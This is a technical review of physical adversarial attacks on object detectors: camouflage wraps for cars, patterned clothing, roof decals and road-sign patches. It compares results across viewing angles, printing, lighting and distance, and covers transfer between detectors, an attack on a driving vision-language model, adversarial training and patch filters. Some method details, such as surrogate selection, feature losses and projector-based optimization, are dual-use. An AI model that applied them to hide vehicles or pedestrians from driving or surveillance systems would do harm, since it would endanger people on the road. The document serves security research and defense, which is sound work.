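R-PGA replaces the mesh with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many soft-edged ellipsoids fitted to ordinary photographs. This representation is realistic, fast to render and differentiable, so an attacker can work from a real car instead of a simulator's model. But the standard version lets each ellipsoid's color vary with the viewing direction, so an optimizer can give the same part of the car different colors from the left and from the right, which paint cannot do. Lou and colleagues separated the surface's own color from the light falling on it and optimized only the color. They could then relight the car in different ways during optimization, while an image-generation model adjusted the background to match.

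They also gave up uniform sampling of views, the weakness of averaging that Xu and colleagues had met with two detectors. The program keeps a running difficulty score *s* for each combination of angle, distance and lighting, and draws combination *i* with probability

P(*i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ/τ).

The paper's experiments use τ = 1. With that setting and only two views, scoring 2 and 1, the harder view would be chosen 73% of the time. Favoring harder views approximates minimizing the worst case instead of the average.

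### Results by viewing angle

Liang and colleagues compared seven finishes on the same simulated Audi. They moved the camera around the car in 2-degree steps at each of eight elevation angles, where 0 degrees is level with the car. The numbers are AP, in percent, for YOLO v3, the detector they used to compute their pattern.

| Elevation | Normal paint | DAS | FCA | DTA | ACTIVE | RAUCA | Gradient calibration |
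|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.57 | 93.37 | 93.37 | 76.80 | 65.19 | 38.67 | 12.53 |
| 5° | 99.23 | 95.58 | 73.48 | 64.09 | 66.30 | 23.20 | 2.51 |
| 10° | 99.56 | 99.45 | 64.09 | 60.22 | 36.46 | 4.97 | 2.24 |
| 15° | 98.23 | 93.37 | 65.75 | 72.38 | 32.60 | 9.94 | 0.00 |
| 20° | 99.78 | 98.34 | 70.17 | 82.87 | 37.57 | 13.26 | 0.00 |
| 30° | 96.24 | 95.58 | 39.78 | 56.91 | 19.34 | 13.81 | 0.00 |
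| 45° | 85.42 | 73.48 | 10.50 | 22.10 | 0.00 | 1.66 | 0.00 |
| 60° | 45.30 | 45.30 | 3.31 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 90.17 | 86.81 | 52.56 | 54.49 | 32.18 | 13.19 | 2.16 |

The averages overstate how well the attacks work against a camera on another car. At 60 degrees YOLO v3 already detects cars with normal paint poorly, so the zeros in that row mean less than those at 15 or 20 degrees. A camera 1.5 meters above the road looks down by only about 4 degrees to see the middle of a car 10 meters away. In that range AP stays above 65% with FCA and ACTIVE. With RAUCA it averages 13.19% overall but is 38.67% at ground level. Even with the new method, nearly three quarters of the remaining score comes from the 0-degree row.

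Liang and colleagues attribute this to the car's unpainted parts, above all the tires, which are a strong cue for a car and drop out of sight as the camera rises. The explanation is plausible, though they infer it from the pattern of results. Lowering the camera to ground level also hides the roof and hood, two of the largest painted areas, so glass, lights and wheels make up more of the visible car. Lou and colleagues found that three methods failed at similar angles, which also suggests that the cause lies more in the car and its uncovered parts than in any one pattern.

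The table's results are for a car 10 meters away in sunset light. At noon, RAUCA's average AP over the same angles rises to 29.63% and the new method's to 5.25%. The abstract gives the new method's lead as an 11.03% gain in "attack success rate", but this number is the difference in average AP between the table's last two columns.

R-PGA does better still in its own simulated tests, which include views from directly overhead and distances of up to 20 meters. The results with printed patterns are less clear-cut. Lou and colleagues put each pattern on a 1:24 scale model Audi and took about 1,200 photographs per method. RAUCA-E2E in the table is a later version of RAUCA that optimizes the texture map directly.

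| Finish | AP for YOLO v3, simulated | AP for YOLO v3, printed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 52.5% | 91.3% |
| DTA | 34.6% | 83.3% |
| ACTIVE | 19.3% | 32.8% |
| Gradient calibration | 12.1% | 56.2% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 11.2% | 34.5% |
| R-PGA | 2.3% | 28.4% |

The two columns cover different angles and distances, so only the order of the methods can be compared. That order changes, since gradient calibration beats ACTIVE in simulation but does much worse than ACTIVE in the printed test. Lou and colleagues call RAUCA-E2E the strongest competitor, but ACTIVE, a method from 2023, came closest to R-PGA in the printed test, 4.4 points behind. They photographed the printed models only from 30 and 60 degrees above, which leaves out the ground-level views where camouflage had been weakest. Two newer detectors, DINO and GLIP, still reached AP of 74% and 67% on the simulated R-PGA car.

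Covering the whole body seems to solve much of the problem of sideways views of people. Wang, Long and colleagues built camouflage clothing from small computed tiles and tested it in simulation against YOLO v5. Its success rate stayed above 95% at all six horizontal angles they tried, and fell only from 99% to 89% as the camera rose from 5 to 30 degrees. Unrepeated patches from *AdvReal* dropped from 81% at the front to 47% at 90 degrees, where random camouflage scored 49%, so the patches were adding nothing. Distance reduced the tiled clothing's success more than angle did, from 96% at 3 meters to 61% at 9 meters, even though the random pattern's rate had risen to 32% by then. The team also had the clothing made and reported success above 90% at most angles around a real wearer, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

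### The cost in conspicuousness

A car covered in computed color is hard for a human to overlook. Suryanto and colleagues described DTA's result as an unnatural mosaic, and for ACTIVE they added a penalty that pulls each color toward the most common colors in the background. The penalty reuses the non-printability score, with background colors in place of printable ones. They compared the result to graffiti, which people may accept on a vehicle but will still notice.

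In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) train an image generator to repaint the vehicle in a photograph in the style of either its immediate surroundings or something typical of the scene, such as grass in the countryside. The training loss rewards matching that style, preserving the original vehicle's light and dark areas so that its shape survives, and lowering the detector's confidence. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, AP for Faster R-CNN fell from 85.6% to 15.0% with the first style and 16.6% with the second. On aerial photographs of New Zealand, it fell from 98.3% to 18.3% and 27.5%, respectively.

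In a survey, people preferred these images to those from two older methods 53% of the time for the first style and 85% for the second. But they were asked which image best matched the reference area, not whether they would notice the vehicle. The method also avoids the problem that makes camouflage hard, because it produces a new edit for each photograph and, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, models neither 3D shape nor changes of viewpoint. For the physical test, they projected edited images onto small 3D-printed models and photographed them again. Detection confidence dropped, but this does not show that one coat of paint would work from several sides.

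*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents clothing designed to hide people from drones. It uses an image generator to produce the texture and a moving 3D body to render it. One penalty draws the colors toward military greens, yellows and grays, and another keeps the local contrast close to that of real camouflage. In simulation, the clothing hid the wearer from Faster R-CNN 93.0% of the time and from YOLO v8 66.9% of the time when the pattern was optimized against the same detector. UV-Attack, a 2025 method without the color restriction, reached 43.3% and 58.4%, respectively. When the person's size was not varied during training, *VFACamou*'s success rate against Faster R-CNN fell to 59.0%.

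There is less evidence that this clothing looks natural. Yan and colleagues report a color similarity to the surroundings of 75%, compared with 64% without the penalties, but they report no test with human observers. They filmed a wearer from a drone, in varying poses and from varying distances, but the simulated training covered elevation angles of only 2 to 18 degrees. A drone 10 meters up views a person at more than 18 degrees once it comes within roughly 30 meters.

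## What printing, light and distance take away

A pattern usually works less well on a real object than in a digital image. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference for five objects, including a model car and a stop sign, half a meter from the camera. Without a patch, two detectors recognized the objects with an average confidence of 0.97. Patches added digitally lowered this to 0.66. The same patches, printed on a professional machine that costs about $35,000, lowered it only to 0.90, so about three quarters of the effect was lost. The team ran two standard attacks at their default settings, and a patch computed to allow for the printer's effects would probably lose less. But the objects were close, motionless and indoors, so the loss could be greater for distant or moving objects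 outdoors.

### From the file to the surface

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measures how far printed colors stray from those on a screen, using a printed and scanned chart of 216 colors. The median difference between the requested and printed colors was 14.4, on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. The printed colors were on average 46% less vivid.

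Duller colors do not always weaken an attack. Shrestha and colleagues computed two patches for vehicle roofs with the same settings but different palettes, one of evenly spaced screen colors and the other of colors the printer had produced. In simulated aerial images, the printable patch did better against three of six models that label every pixel of an image, and worse against two of four detectors. Both patches had little effect on the detectors, at most 2.6 percentage points more than an ordinary decal of the same size. Palettes with the same number of colors and similar lightness and vividness, but different hues, gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6% against one model. The choice of colors therefore seems to matter more than how vivid they are.

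A shiny surface also reflects the sun and sky on top of the pattern. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put patches printed on coated paper on car roofs and filmed them from about 40 and 60 meters up. In a car park, one patch cut YOLO v3's object score to 21% of its usual value in the shade, but only to 51% in direct sun. On a side street, the difference was smaller for one patch and absent for another. Glare is a likely cause, although direct sun can also overexpose the image.

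### Light and the camera

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, a benchmark that places patches on photographed road signs, approximate the effect of light on a printed color value *p* as

*p*′ = α*p* + β,

where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, black (0) becomes 0.2 and white (1) becomes 0.7, so every difference within the pattern shrinks by half. Overexposure does more damage. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, every value above 0.625 reaches the camera's maximum of 1, and the camera records all those colors as the same white. No later processing can bring the differences back.

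The lens then spreads the light from each point over neighboring pixels, and movement smears it further. Most sensors measure only one color at each pixel, so the camera's software estimates the other two from nearby pixels. It also removes noise, sharpens edges and corrects the color balance. Surveillance cameras and drones usually compress their video, which discards fine detail, especially in color.

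According to *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021), attack designers had generally assumed that a pattern would pass through the camera intact. The paper's attacks target individual types of camera by exploiting slight differences in how they process images, so an attack that works on one camera may fail on another.

Even an unchanged scene looks slightly different in each picture. When Biton and colleagues photographed such a scene every 30 seconds under constant light, 78% of the pixels changed between pictures. They also found that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches, but most would have differed between two photographs of the same print.

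### How many pixels are left

Distance limits how much of the pattern can reach the detector. By the pinhole relation, the size in pixels of an object seen from the front is its real size times the focal length in pixels, divided by its distance.

Shrestha and colleagues used a simulated drone camera with a resolution of 1,280 by 720 pixels, a focal length of 710.79 pixels and a horizontal field of view of 84 degrees. A 50-centimeter patch 5 meters from that camera is 710.79 × 0.5 / 5 ≈ 71 pixels wide in the image.

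| Distance | Width of a 50 cm patch | Pixels on the whole patch | Surface covered by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 71 pixels | about 5,050 | 0.7 cm across |
| 20 m | 18 pixels | about 320 | 2.8 cm across |
| 50 m | 7 pixels | about 50 | 7 cm across |

The patch that Wu and colleagues computed for a sweatshirt had 112,500 color values. At 50 meters, this camera would record about 150 values for the whole patch. Stripes narrower than 7 centimeters would blend into gray, and only seven wider ones would fit. Many detectors also shrink the image first, often to a width of 640 pixels, which would leave the patch less than 4 pixels across. A lens with twice the focal length would make up for this shrinking but cover a narrower area.

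This can change which attack works best, as it did in Woo and Lee's tests. In digital tests, long strips around the car reduced the object score by 86%, compared with 73% for a patch on its roof. In the street tests from 40 meters up, the roof patches reduced the score by 66% to 80%, while the strips reduced it by 57% in one test and 25% in another. Woo and Lee think the roof patch did better because it was more consistently visible. Its size probably helped too, because the strips were only 20 centimeters wide, which would be less than 4 pixels at that distance in the camera described above.

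In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found printed patches "entirely ineffective". They filmed a Jeep in the California desert, mostly from a height of 400 feet (about 120 meters), where glare and dust also altered the patches' appearance. They had computed the patches on other aerial images, so the change of scene may have contributed to the failure.

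But distance can also help the attacker, because the object shrinks along with the pattern and gives the detector less information. In tests of *AdvSerial* (2026), an attack on roadside pedestrian detectors, a person walked at distances of 5 to 30 meters from the camera. In good light, the detectors reliably found the person without the pattern throughout their working range, but when the pattern was present their confidence fell steadily with distance. Faster R-CNN and a transformer-based detector still worked fairly well at close range, so a vehicle using one of them might detect the person as it approached, though perhaps late.

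### Changing one condition at a time

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tried to separate these effects. They used a webcam to film a fixed indoor scene containing household objects and a picture of a person. They tested a global patch, meant to suppress every YOLO v3 detection wherever it was placed in the scene, and a local patch, which had to overlap the object it was meant to hide from YOLO v5. They printed both on ordinary paper and varied their size, angle and lighting, then tried to reproduce the results digitally.

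Changes of size and angle had similar effects in both settings, although the digital patch was stronger. The global patch still worked when tilted up to 40 degrees away from the camera, but failed when rotated more than 20 degrees in its own plane. YOLO v5's confidence in the person fell as the local patch grew, from 0.70 without a patch to 0.68 with a 4-centimeter patch, 0.17 at 7 centimeters and 0 at 11. A patch of random noise served as a control to check whether the larger patches worked simply by covering the object.

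Light was harder to reproduce. With the camera's exposure time fixed, the printed global patch lost all its effect once the image became overexposed, while the digital version worked at every brightness. The local patch gave mixed results:

| Object | Confidence with no patch, normal light | With patch, 6 lux | With patch, 15 lux | With patch, 61 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a person | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
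| Bottle | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Potted plant | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Tennis racket | 0.92 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

More light helped the patch hide the first three objects but made the racket easier to detect. Schack and colleagues suggest that overexposed spots affected the local patch less, but they have no firm explanation for the racket.

They also lit the scene with a colored lamp and trained a small neural network to find the digital color changes that best matched the result. Under one color, YOLO v3's AP, averaged over the kinds of object, was 0.40 in the real scene and 0.14 in the digital copy. The abstract's "up to a 64% discrepancy" comes from this result. Because it rests on a single lighting condition and a network trained on 23 photographs, it does not measure how much effectiveness a patch typically loses. It shows that adjusting brightness, contrast and color, as most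 attack programs do, can be a poor substitute for a real change of light.

### Real road signs and a real car

Hingun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about light from a much larger sample. For each of 14,651 signs in street photographs, they worked out how a patch on it would be slanted and lit, then drew the patch to match. To check the method, they photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without printed patches. They also ran a simpler test, common in earlier work, that pastes one clean drawing of each sign onto random backgrounds. The table groups the signs into 11 shapes and sizes and gives the share of detected signs that a patch hid or made the detector mislabel, first in the simple test and then in the street photographs.

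| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73.1%, then 39.2% | 88.6%, then 38.9% | 56.9%, then 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 88.3%, then 56.1% | 91.1%, then 52.8% | 72.6%, then 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6%, then 82.0% | 100%, then 86.1% | 96.4%, then 83.5% |

The simple test overstated the success of every attack, and its results for a given type of sign were a poor predictor of results on real signs. Leaving out the realistic lighting raised the success rate by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN, more than simplifying the geometry did. Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less of a threat than people had believed. That holds for small patches, but the largest patches still worked on more than four in five signs, and Eykholt and colleagues' stickers were about that size. Hingun and colleagues also used only 50 photographs to make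 each patch, and an attacker could use more. But retraining Faster R-CNN on patched images cut the smallest patch's success rate to 5.1%.

Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a Peugeot 307 in matte film printed with a camouflage pattern computed against YOLO v3 (*Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*). They took 394 outdoor photographs of the car with and without the film, from all sides and from a rooftop about two stories up. The next table gives the share of cars that each detector missed without and with the pattern.

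| Detector | Simulation | 1:24 scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v5 | 28.8%, then 59.5% | 31.6%, then 19.8% | 3.9%, then 17.0% |
| YOLO v8 | 29.2%, then 63.2% | 39.7%, then 47.3% | 4.7%, then 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1%, then 63.3% | 32.8%, then 62.8% | 0%, then 2.5% |

On the real car, the pattern raised YOLO v5's miss rate by 13 points, compared with 31 in simulation. Faster R-CNN and SSD, an older detector, missed the wrapped car slightly less often than the plain one. Di and colleagues took the wrapped-car and plain-car photographs about a week apart, so small differences may come from the weather or camera positions. The detectors also missed far more plain cars in simulation than in the real photographs, so the simulated test was harder to begin with.

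Part of the loss came from how the team made the wrap. They computed the pattern for a different car, then stretched and trimmed it to fit the Peugeot and enlarged it from a design for a 1:24 model. An attacker who computed the pattern for the target car could avoid this loss. The uncovered windows, wheels and headlights would still let a detector find the car, as they did in simulation.

Di and colleagues also report that the camouflage worked less well in the evening, when YOLO v5 missed only 7.6% of the wrapped cars. But they give no evening results for the plain car, and the evening pictures may have been easier, since Faster R-CNN missed only 0.5% of the wrapped cars in them, compared with 13.6% of the plain cars by day. In pictures taken from a drone overhead, several detectors labelled the car a cell phone, a bottle or a snowboard. That fits the simulated results, in which camouflage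 worked best from above, though the team took only 26 drone pictures.

### How attackers respond

Attackers can correct for some of these losses in advance. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, corrects the colors using a photographed color board. Xu and colleagues did the same for T-shirts, but with a formula instead of a small neural network. Woo and Lee added simulated rain, fog and snow to their optimization and concluded that it did not help, though their figures are mixed. With the simulated weather, the roof patch reduced the object score by 54% instead of 73%, but it lowered the detector's AP slightly further, to 4.1% instead of 6.0%.

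Biton and colleagues avoid printing with a method called PAPLA. A projector shines the current patch onto the object, a camera photographs it, and a program uses the photograph to update the patch, repeatedly. Each photograph already includes the effects of the light, the lens and the camera's processing, so the program does not have to simulate them. In the laboratory, printed patches left YOLO v3's confidence at 1.00 for a stop sign and 0.96 for a model car. Patches learned with the projector lowered these to 0 and 0.16.

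These results come from a single lens. When the team used a stereo camera and took the higher score from its two lenses, the stop sign scored 0.13 and the car 0.59. A second view from slightly to one side undid much of the effect on the car. Surface color also matters. PAPLA hid white, light gray and yellow cups completely but lowered the confidence for a blue one by only 45%. Across 81 runs with the model car, the median reduction was 45% from straight ahead and 6% to 11% from 20 degrees to either side.

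Outdoors, PAPLA reduced YOLO v4's confidence in a parked car from 0.95 to 0, and in a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39, which is still above YOLO's usual detection threshold of 0.25. PAPLA therefore removes most of the difference between digital and physical results, but only for a stationary object with a suitable surface and a clear line of sight from the projector. The loop also fits the patch to one camera position, whereas the camera on an approaching car records the object from many positions.

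*Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses distance with a self-similar pattern, which repeats its design at smaller sizes. By the pinhole relation, a 50-centimeter copy seen from 20 meters covers the same 18 pixels as a 12.5-centimeter copy seen from 5 meters, so the detector can receive much the same pattern at both distances. The small copies also help at close range, when part of the patch may be outside the picture. Li and colleagues also simulate the blur that comes with distance. They report high success rates against several detectors in digital tests, and say that simulated and physical trials confirmed the patch's robustness to changes in light, movement and angle. Repeating the design does not reduce the effects of ink or glare, and it stops helping once the largest copy is only a few pixels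 wide.

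## Patterns against unknown and retrained detectors

In most of the tests so far, the attacker could run the target detector while computing the pattern. An attacker in the field rarely can, and usually has to compute the pattern on another detector, called a surrogate, and rely on the attack transferring to the target detector. The pattern stays the same once it is on the object, but the detector's owner can retrain or replace the detector.

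### Why patterns transfer, and why unevenly

Detectors from different developers often learn from the same photographs, most commonly those in COCO. Each detector learns whatever features best pick out people or cars in those photographs, so two detectors can rely on much the same features. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that networks of different designs produce similar internal features when they do the same task. A pattern that suppresses these shared features in one detector may therefore suppress them in another.

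The overlap between two detectors, *a* and *b*, can be measured from their gradients, the lists of color changes that would raise each detector's loss fastest. Liu and colleagues use the cosine similarity

S = (g_a · g_b) / (|g_a| |g_b|),

which is 1 when both detectors call for the same changes and −1 when they call for opposite ones. If the attacker takes a small step η against g_a, the loss on detector *b* changes by about −η(g_a · g_b). With gradients of equal length and S = 0.2, the loss on *b* falls a fifth as much as the loss on *a*. With a negative S it rises.

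Patterns transfer best between closely related detectors. In the simulated tests of *AdvSerial*, a pattern computed on YOLO v5 succeeded 87% of the time against YOLO v2, but patterns from YOLO detectors succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time against Faster R-CNN. The weakest of these did no better than plain white and gray patches, which reached 6%. Another table in the same paper lists a 79% success rate for a YOLO v2 pattern against Faster R-CNN, which is hard to reconcile with the 4% to 30% range. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also reports strong transfer between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN in both directions.

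How well a pattern transfers also depends on which detector it was computed on. Patterns computed on D-DETR, a transformer, fooled YOLO detectors about 74% of the time, while YOLO patterns fooled D-DETR 16% to 62% of the time. (Transformers can relate distant parts of an image directly, while older convolutional networks such as YOLO v2 build up their features from small neighborhoods of pixels.) S cannot explain this difference because it is the same in both directions. It describes only a small step from one starting pattern, and a finished pattern results from thousands of steps.

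Age and image resolution also matter. With older patches computed on YOLO v2, the small versions of YOLO v8, v10 and v12 still found 92% to 98% of people. The *AdvSerial* pattern lowered this to 64% for YOLO v8 and 67% for YOLO v10, but YOLO v12 still found 92%. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that patches computed on low-resolution photographs usually do poorly in high-resolution driving scenes.

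### Computing on several detectors at once

An attacker can make a pattern less dependent on one surrogate by computing it on several. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with AdvAD, which adds the losses from YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN and adjusts the weight of each loss during optimization. The table gives AP on COCO photographs, averaged over all object classes, with a patch pasted onto each object.

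| Patch | YOLO v5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gray | 58.9% | 47.0% | 56.9% |
| Thys and colleagues, computed on YOLO v5 | 25.2% | 33.6% | 37.5% |
| T-SEA, computed on YOLO v5 | 28.2% | 34.4% | 40.1% |
| AdvAD, on YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1% |
| AdvAD, on YOLO v5 and SSD | 33.1% | 33.9% | 21.0% |
| AdvAD, on Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2% | 28.3% | 29.0% |
| AdvAD, on all three | 22.9% | 29.4% | 30.7% |

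SSD is the only detector in the table that the program did not use to compute the standard version of AdvAD. Against SSD, AdvAD beat the older patch by 5.4 points, a modest gain compared with the older patch's 19-point lead over plain gray. Including the target detector among the surrogates did not always help. The patch computed on Faster R-CNN and SSD worked better against YOLO v5 than the one computed on YOLO v5 and SSD.

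The adjustable weights contributed almost nothing, since removing them raised AP by at most 0.4 points. The paper's formula lowers each detector's weight in proportion to its loss, so the program gives less weight to the detector it is failing to fool. Xu and colleagues had done the opposite with their T-shirt. Zhu and colleagues also printed the patches and photographed them on people and vehicles, but they give only example pictures, with no success rates.

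To choose surrogates, Liu and colleagues' framework, JMOF, computes S for every pair in a pool of detectors. It starts with the least similar pair, then repeatedly adds the detector that has least in common with those already chosen. This process selected YOLO v3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet. In their tests, Faster R-CNN and its close relative Cascade R-CNN made a much worse pair than two dissimilar detectors did. Adding a third and then a fourth surrogate improved transfer each time, but a fifth added little.

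Dissimilar detectors also produce conflicting gradients for the paint, and the conflict varies over the car. Two detectors' gradients may agree on the roof but conflict on the doors. JMOF therefore divides the texture map into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels. Within each tile, it recombines the detectors' gradients so that they are perpendicular and equally long, which prevents any one detector from dominating. It then gives more weight to the detectors that still detect the car. Without the tiles, the attack's success rate fell from 82% to 71% against unseen convolutional detectors and from 80% to 74% against unseen transformers.

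Those results come from CARLA, with the camera 5 to 40 meters from the car and up to 50 degrees above it. The unseen detectors included RTMDet, Swin-S and two versions of the transformer PVT. On a 1:18 model car wrapped in printed film, the success rates were 73% for unseen convolutional detectors and 71% for unseen transformers. The attack succeeded less often against the four surrogates, at 77% in simulation and 66% on the model car, probably because the selection favors detectors that are hard to fool together. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the detector's confidence is below 50%, so a system with YOLO's default threshold of 25% would still report some of the cars they count as successes.

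### Attacking features instead of scores

The last layers of a detector turn its internal features into boxes and scores, and they differ more between designs than the features do. A pattern that only lowers the scores can exploit quirks of those last layers, which another detector may not share. JMOF therefore adds a second loss,

L(features) = average over layers of log(1 + μ² + √(σ² + ε)),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the features inside the car's outline, and ε is a small constant that keeps the gradient stable. Lowering μ² weakens the detector's response to the car, and lowering σ² removes the peaks that mark parts such as wheels and windows.

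Attacking features improved transfer but did not work well alone. When Liu and colleagues removed the feature loss, success against unseen detectors fell by 13 to 15 points. When they removed the score loss instead, success fell to 42% against convolutional detectors and 47% against transformers.

They also tried to fool other kinds of vision model with the same paint. Camouflage computed on the detector Swin-T and on KNet, which labels every pixel of an image, cut the overlap between MaskFormer's outline of the car and the true one from 85% to 27%, although MaskFormer was not used to compute the pattern. Covering the second task made the pattern less effective against the detector Cascade R-CNN, whose AP was 29% with this pattern and 22% with one computed on two detectors.

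Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in words. Such a model has no single detection score to lower, so a feature attack is a natural choice. Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, painted a simulated car to mislead Dolphins, a model that describes traffic scenes and recommends what the driver should do. They optimized the paint to make the car's features as different as possible from those of the plain car, both in the model's encoder and in the projector, which passes the encoder's features to the language model.

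The attack succeeded in 78% of planning tasks, 56% of prediction tasks and 28% of perception tasks, an average of 54%. RAUCA, a camouflage computed against ordinary detectors, averaged 24%, and random paint never succeeded. The planning figure is the most worrying for a car, although the results come from written answers about simulated pictures and no vehicle acted on them. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the attack, which their title calls "universal", works mainly when the attacker has the target model, so attacking features evidently does not guarantee transfer.

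### Training the detector on attacks

The defender's most direct response is adversarial training, which means adding computed attacks to the images the detector learns from. In its general form, the developer looks for the weights *w* that minimize

E[ max L(*w*, *x* + δ, *y*) ],

where *x* is a training image, *y* the correct boxes, δ the attack, and L the detector's error. The maximum is over the attacks the developer allows. The program keeps recomputing δ as the detector improves, so the detector does not simply learn to recognize one fixed pattern.

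*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of attack when training a detector. It places a patch on half the objects in the training images, at a random position inside each object's box, because the detector could use a fixed position as a clue to where the box should go. It divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half to which the detector is most sensitive. It also adds faint computed noise to the whole image, changing each color value by at most 4 levels out of 255. To save time, it uses the same gradient calculation to update both the attack and the detector.

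The next table gives AP for Faster R-CNN on images of people. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns that cover a person's clothes, and AdvCaT looks like ordinary camouflage. For each row, the attacker computed new patterns with full access to the retrained detector.

| Training | Photographs, no pattern | Patch by Thys and colleagues | Rendered people, no pattern | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
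| Ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faint noise only (AdvOD) | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Retraining lowered the detector's score on clean photographs by 0.8 points, but the retrained detector did better than the original on rendered people. Patterned clothing still lowered its AP by about a third.

Most of the protection came from the faint noise. With patches alone, AP was 35.4% against the patch attack, slightly worse than after ordinary training, and below 2% against both kinds of clothing. Adding the noise raised AP to 72.8% against the patch and to 24.9% and 19.5% against the clothing. Li and colleagues could not simply train on larger patches, because too large a patch hides so much of the object that the detector learns poorly.

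The gains were less even on other detectors. For FCOS, a one-stage detector, AP against the patch rose only from 53.9% to 58.0%, while against AdvTexture it rose from 0 to 55.1%. For DN-DETR, a transformer, AP against AdvTexture reached only 16.8%. Li and colleagues left out the YOLO detectors because the method needs a starting network that has already had adversarial training, and none was available for YOLO. This is a practical limitation because YOLO is widely used. They also ran the retrained Faster R-CNN on four videos of people in real patterned clothing and report that it detected the people in most frames.

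### Removing the patch before detection

Another option is to leave the detector unchanged and add a filter in front of it that finds patches and blacks them out. Developers had tested such filters in very different ways, so their results were hard to compare. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran 11 defenses on a common set of 94,000 images, made with 94 patches from 13 attack methods against 11 detectors. Their results for six of the filters are below, with clean-image figures from the paper's supplement. The worst case is the lowest AP for any combination of detector and attack.

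| Filter | AP without patches | Average AP with patches | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 30.7% | – |
| SAC | 92.7% | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| NAPGuard | 92.7% | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| PAD | 91.4% | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NutNet | 89.4% | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| LGS | 86.6% | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| DIFFender | 86.6% | 56.2% | 12.0% |

NutNet did best overall. This network learns to reproduce only ordinary images, then masks whatever it reproduces badly. It takes 71 milliseconds per image, whereas PAD takes about 30 seconds, which is far too slow for a car. Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 printed patches at different distances, angles and light levels. Most filters that did well on digital images also did well on these photographs, but PAD tended to mistake people for patches.

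Patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog, were the hardest to filter out. Against one of them, NAPGuard raised AP only from 71% to 74%. But these patches were weak attacks, since AP without a filter was above 70%, compared with 34% for the patch by Thys and colleagues.

An attacker who knows about the filter can compute a patch that fools both the filter and the detector. Zheng and colleagues added the filter's output to the loss whenever they could calculate its gradient. They easily bypassed SAC, a network that marks the pixels belonging to a patch. LGS, which searches for abrupt changes between pixels, failed against smoother patches. Jedi and Zmask resisted better because they react to properties a patch seems to need, such as dense detail or unusually strong internal responses, so a patch without them is a weaker attack. PAD also resisted, but Zheng and colleagues could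 not calculate gradients through it, so a better attack might still succeed.

Li and colleagues ran similar tests on ten defenses that do not retrain the detector to resist attacks in general. Jedi did best against a patch computed with knowledge of the defense, with an AP of 64.4%, but none of the ten exceeded 6% against patterned clothing. A filter made for a small patch helps little when the pattern covers the whole person, because blacking out the pattern would black out the person too.

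### Does training on one pattern protect against the next?

A fixed pattern on a physical object seems to put the attacker at a disadvantage. Anyone can photograph it, and the defender can add the photographs to the training data, retrain the detector and install it on every camera. The attacker then has to repaint or reprint the pattern on every object.

The evidence supports this for patterns already in use. *PBCAT* tests T-SEA patches computed on the original Faster R-CNN. The patches held that detector's AP to 31.7%, but the retrained detector scored 90.9% against the same patches. Its training had not included T-SEA, so the defender did not need a photograph of the pattern. Hingun and colleagues' success in retraining Faster R-CNN against small patches on road signs supports the same conclusion.

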